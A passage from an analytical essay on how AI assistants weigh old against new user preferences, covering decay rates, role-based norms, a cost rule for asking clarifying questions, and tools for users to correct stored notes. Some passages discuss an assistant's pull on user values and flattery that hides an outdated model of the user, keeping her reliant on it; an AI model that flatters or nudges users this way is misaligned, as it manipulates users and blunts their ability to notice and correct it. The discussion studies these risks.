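Here *w* is how strongly the user adapts to society, α is how strongly the assistant pulls on her, and λ is the weight of the newest observation, equal to 1 − γ. With α and λ both at the default of 0.1, the assistant doubles the user's lag. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the increase to 20%. The assistant's lag behind the user does not depend on α, so a test of how accurately it tracked her would give the same result whether or not it was holding her back.

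This pull is an assumption of the model, not a measured effect. The model also assumes that adapting to society is good for the user, which is not always true. It does show why a decay rate is hard to choose. An assistant that discounts old preferences slowly can anchor people to values they would otherwise leave behind, while one that discounts them quickly soon treats its own influence as the user's taste.

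Asking the user whether she approves of the influence does not fully solve this. Pettigrew discusses a test in which a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it once she knows how it worked. Suppose a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child. The new parent may love the child so much that she approves of the methods, but only because the methods changed what she values.

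### Norms for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role instead of treating a user's preferences as the final target. For a general-purpose assistant, they start from the ideal of a good assistant, which does not assume that it knows for certain what the user wants or that a preference from one context holds in another. It leaves hard choices to the user and helps them make informed decisions. It recognises that the user's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them.

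Preferences still matter under this proposal, but as information. The assistant has to learn that Ruth likes short replies, while norms govern what it does with that knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether answers are helpful, harmless and truthful rather than reporting what they would personally enjoy.

A norm against manipulation could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, at least if Diana had hired the trainer to nudge her. Alice's case is harder because respecting her autonomy supports ordering the burger, while respecting her values may support refusing. A more specific norm, such as reminding her once and then complying, would settle what to do, but someone would have to justify choosing it.

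Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the norms to collective decision. In practice, a few developers may set them for millions of people. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, a common set of developer values draws different communities towards the same views.

Users may also prefer an assistant that does what they want in the moment. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, but acknowledges that markets could select against such systems, since people have kept using media designed to hold their attention despite its harms. It replies that the harm done by systems that follow preferences could create pressure for change. That is possible, but a company losing customers to a more obliging assistant may not be able to wait for that pressure to build.

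### A rule for asking

Many conflicts between old and new signals are about facts that the user could clear up in a few seconds. Let *p* be the chance that a stored preference is stale, *C* the cost of acting on it if it is, and *c* the cost of a question, including the interruption. If the only alternative is to act on the stored preference, the assistant should ask when:

p × C > c

If the assistant can also ignore the preference, it might make a second mistake by dropping one that is still true. Asking is then worthwhile only if following the preference and ignoring it both have an expected loss above *c*, assuming the user answers correctly.

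Suppose a question costs Ruth 10 cents' worth of time and attention, and an allergic reaction costs $10,000, as in the earlier example. The other figures are also illustrative:

| What the assistant would do without asking | Chance that this is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave peanuts out of one recipe | 10% | 20 cents | 2 cents | No |
| Use peanuts because Ruth requested satay | 50% | $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
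| Keep one reply short | 2% | 5 cents | 0.1 cents | No |
| Keep 80 replies short after a month of mixed signals | 50% | $4 | $2 | Yes |

The allergy's age hardly affects what the assistant should do. It can leave peanuts out without asking, because leaving them out unnecessarily does little harm. It should ask before using them unless the chance that Ruth is still allergic is below one in 100,000. Even if it misread the allergy's decay weight of 0.0001 as that chance, it would still ask, because the expected cost of using peanuts would be about $1.

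The assistant shouldn't check every year whether Ruth is still allergic to peanuts, even though one answer would cover many recipes. If peanuts would improve 100 recipes a year and there is a 10% chance that her allergy has gone, the check has an expected benefit of $2. But if one in 1,000 people who are still allergic would tap the wrong answer and later have a reaction, the 90% chance that Ruth is still allergic gives the check an expected cost of $9. The assistant should wait until she wants a dish with peanuts, then ask a question that mentions the allergy and is hard to answer by accident.

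Mistakes about reply length do little harm and are easy to reverse. If a reply is too short, Ruth can ask for more, and her correction gives the assistant new evidence of what she prefers. The assistant should ask her about length only when the evidence is mixed and the answer will affect many replies.

Asking is especially useful for temporary exceptions. Asking Ruth "Is this just for now?" would probably have shown whether the rice and soup was a new diet. But Panthi and colleagues' tests showed that the models that read memory notes don't reliably ask at the right time.

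Besides interrupting people, too many questions may lead them to answer carelessly. Wording also affects the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when told its survival rate but not when told the equivalent death rate. Alice could likewise give different answers to "Are you still avoiding fast food?" and "Shall I order your usual burger?" on the same evening.

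Asking Alice at dinner time will not settle her case, because the answer would come from the self whose authority is in doubt. It is better to ask when she makes the commitment. The assistant could offer to refuse later requests, remind her of her goal, or make her wait a day before cancelling the rule. According to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), people who foresee temptation value ways to bind themselves, while those who are uncertain about the future prefer flexibility. Alice's choice would therefore show which kind of instruction she meant to give. A day's wait would outlast most cravings and be only a short delay if she had really changed her mind.

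### What users can inspect and correct

ChatGPT and Claude already let users correct some mistakes without waiting to be asked. But Tomašev and colleagues note that human control requires people to be able to notice when a correction is needed, as well as to make it. They warn of a "trust trap", in which a user keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with her, even when both are out of date.

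Flattery makes a stale model harder to notice. In their formula, the chance that someone uses the assistant is:

P(use) = e^(−k × (1 − s) × d²)

Here *d* is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's model of them, *k* is how sensitive she is to that mismatch, and *s* is how much flattery hides it from her. With k = 5 and d = 0.5, she uses the assistant 29% of the time if *s* is 0 and 78% if *s* is 0.8. The formula is an assumption about behaviour and has not been fitted to data, but it is a reason not to treat continued use as evidence that an assistant is up to date.

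A settings page helps only if people open it. An assistant can instead state an assumption where it matters, for example by adding "no peanuts, because of your allergy" to a recipe. Ruth can read this in a second and does not have to reply. This suits cases where the assistant's default is safe and a question would burden the user too much.

She also needs other ways to change the record besides deleting a note, because "that was never true", "that has changed", "that applies only when I'm ill" and "stop using that" call for different changes. If she deleted the note about rice and soup, the assistant might infer the same preference again from her old messages. If she instead limited the note to times when she is ill, the assistant could use it the next time she has a fever.

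Decay weights are harder to inspect than notes. Ruth can see that her peanut allergy is on the list and reasonably assume that the assistant will use it, without knowing that the ranking formula has reduced its recency score almost to zero. A designer who keeps such a formula should show her which notes are likely to rank too low to be used, and let her exempt the allergy from decay.
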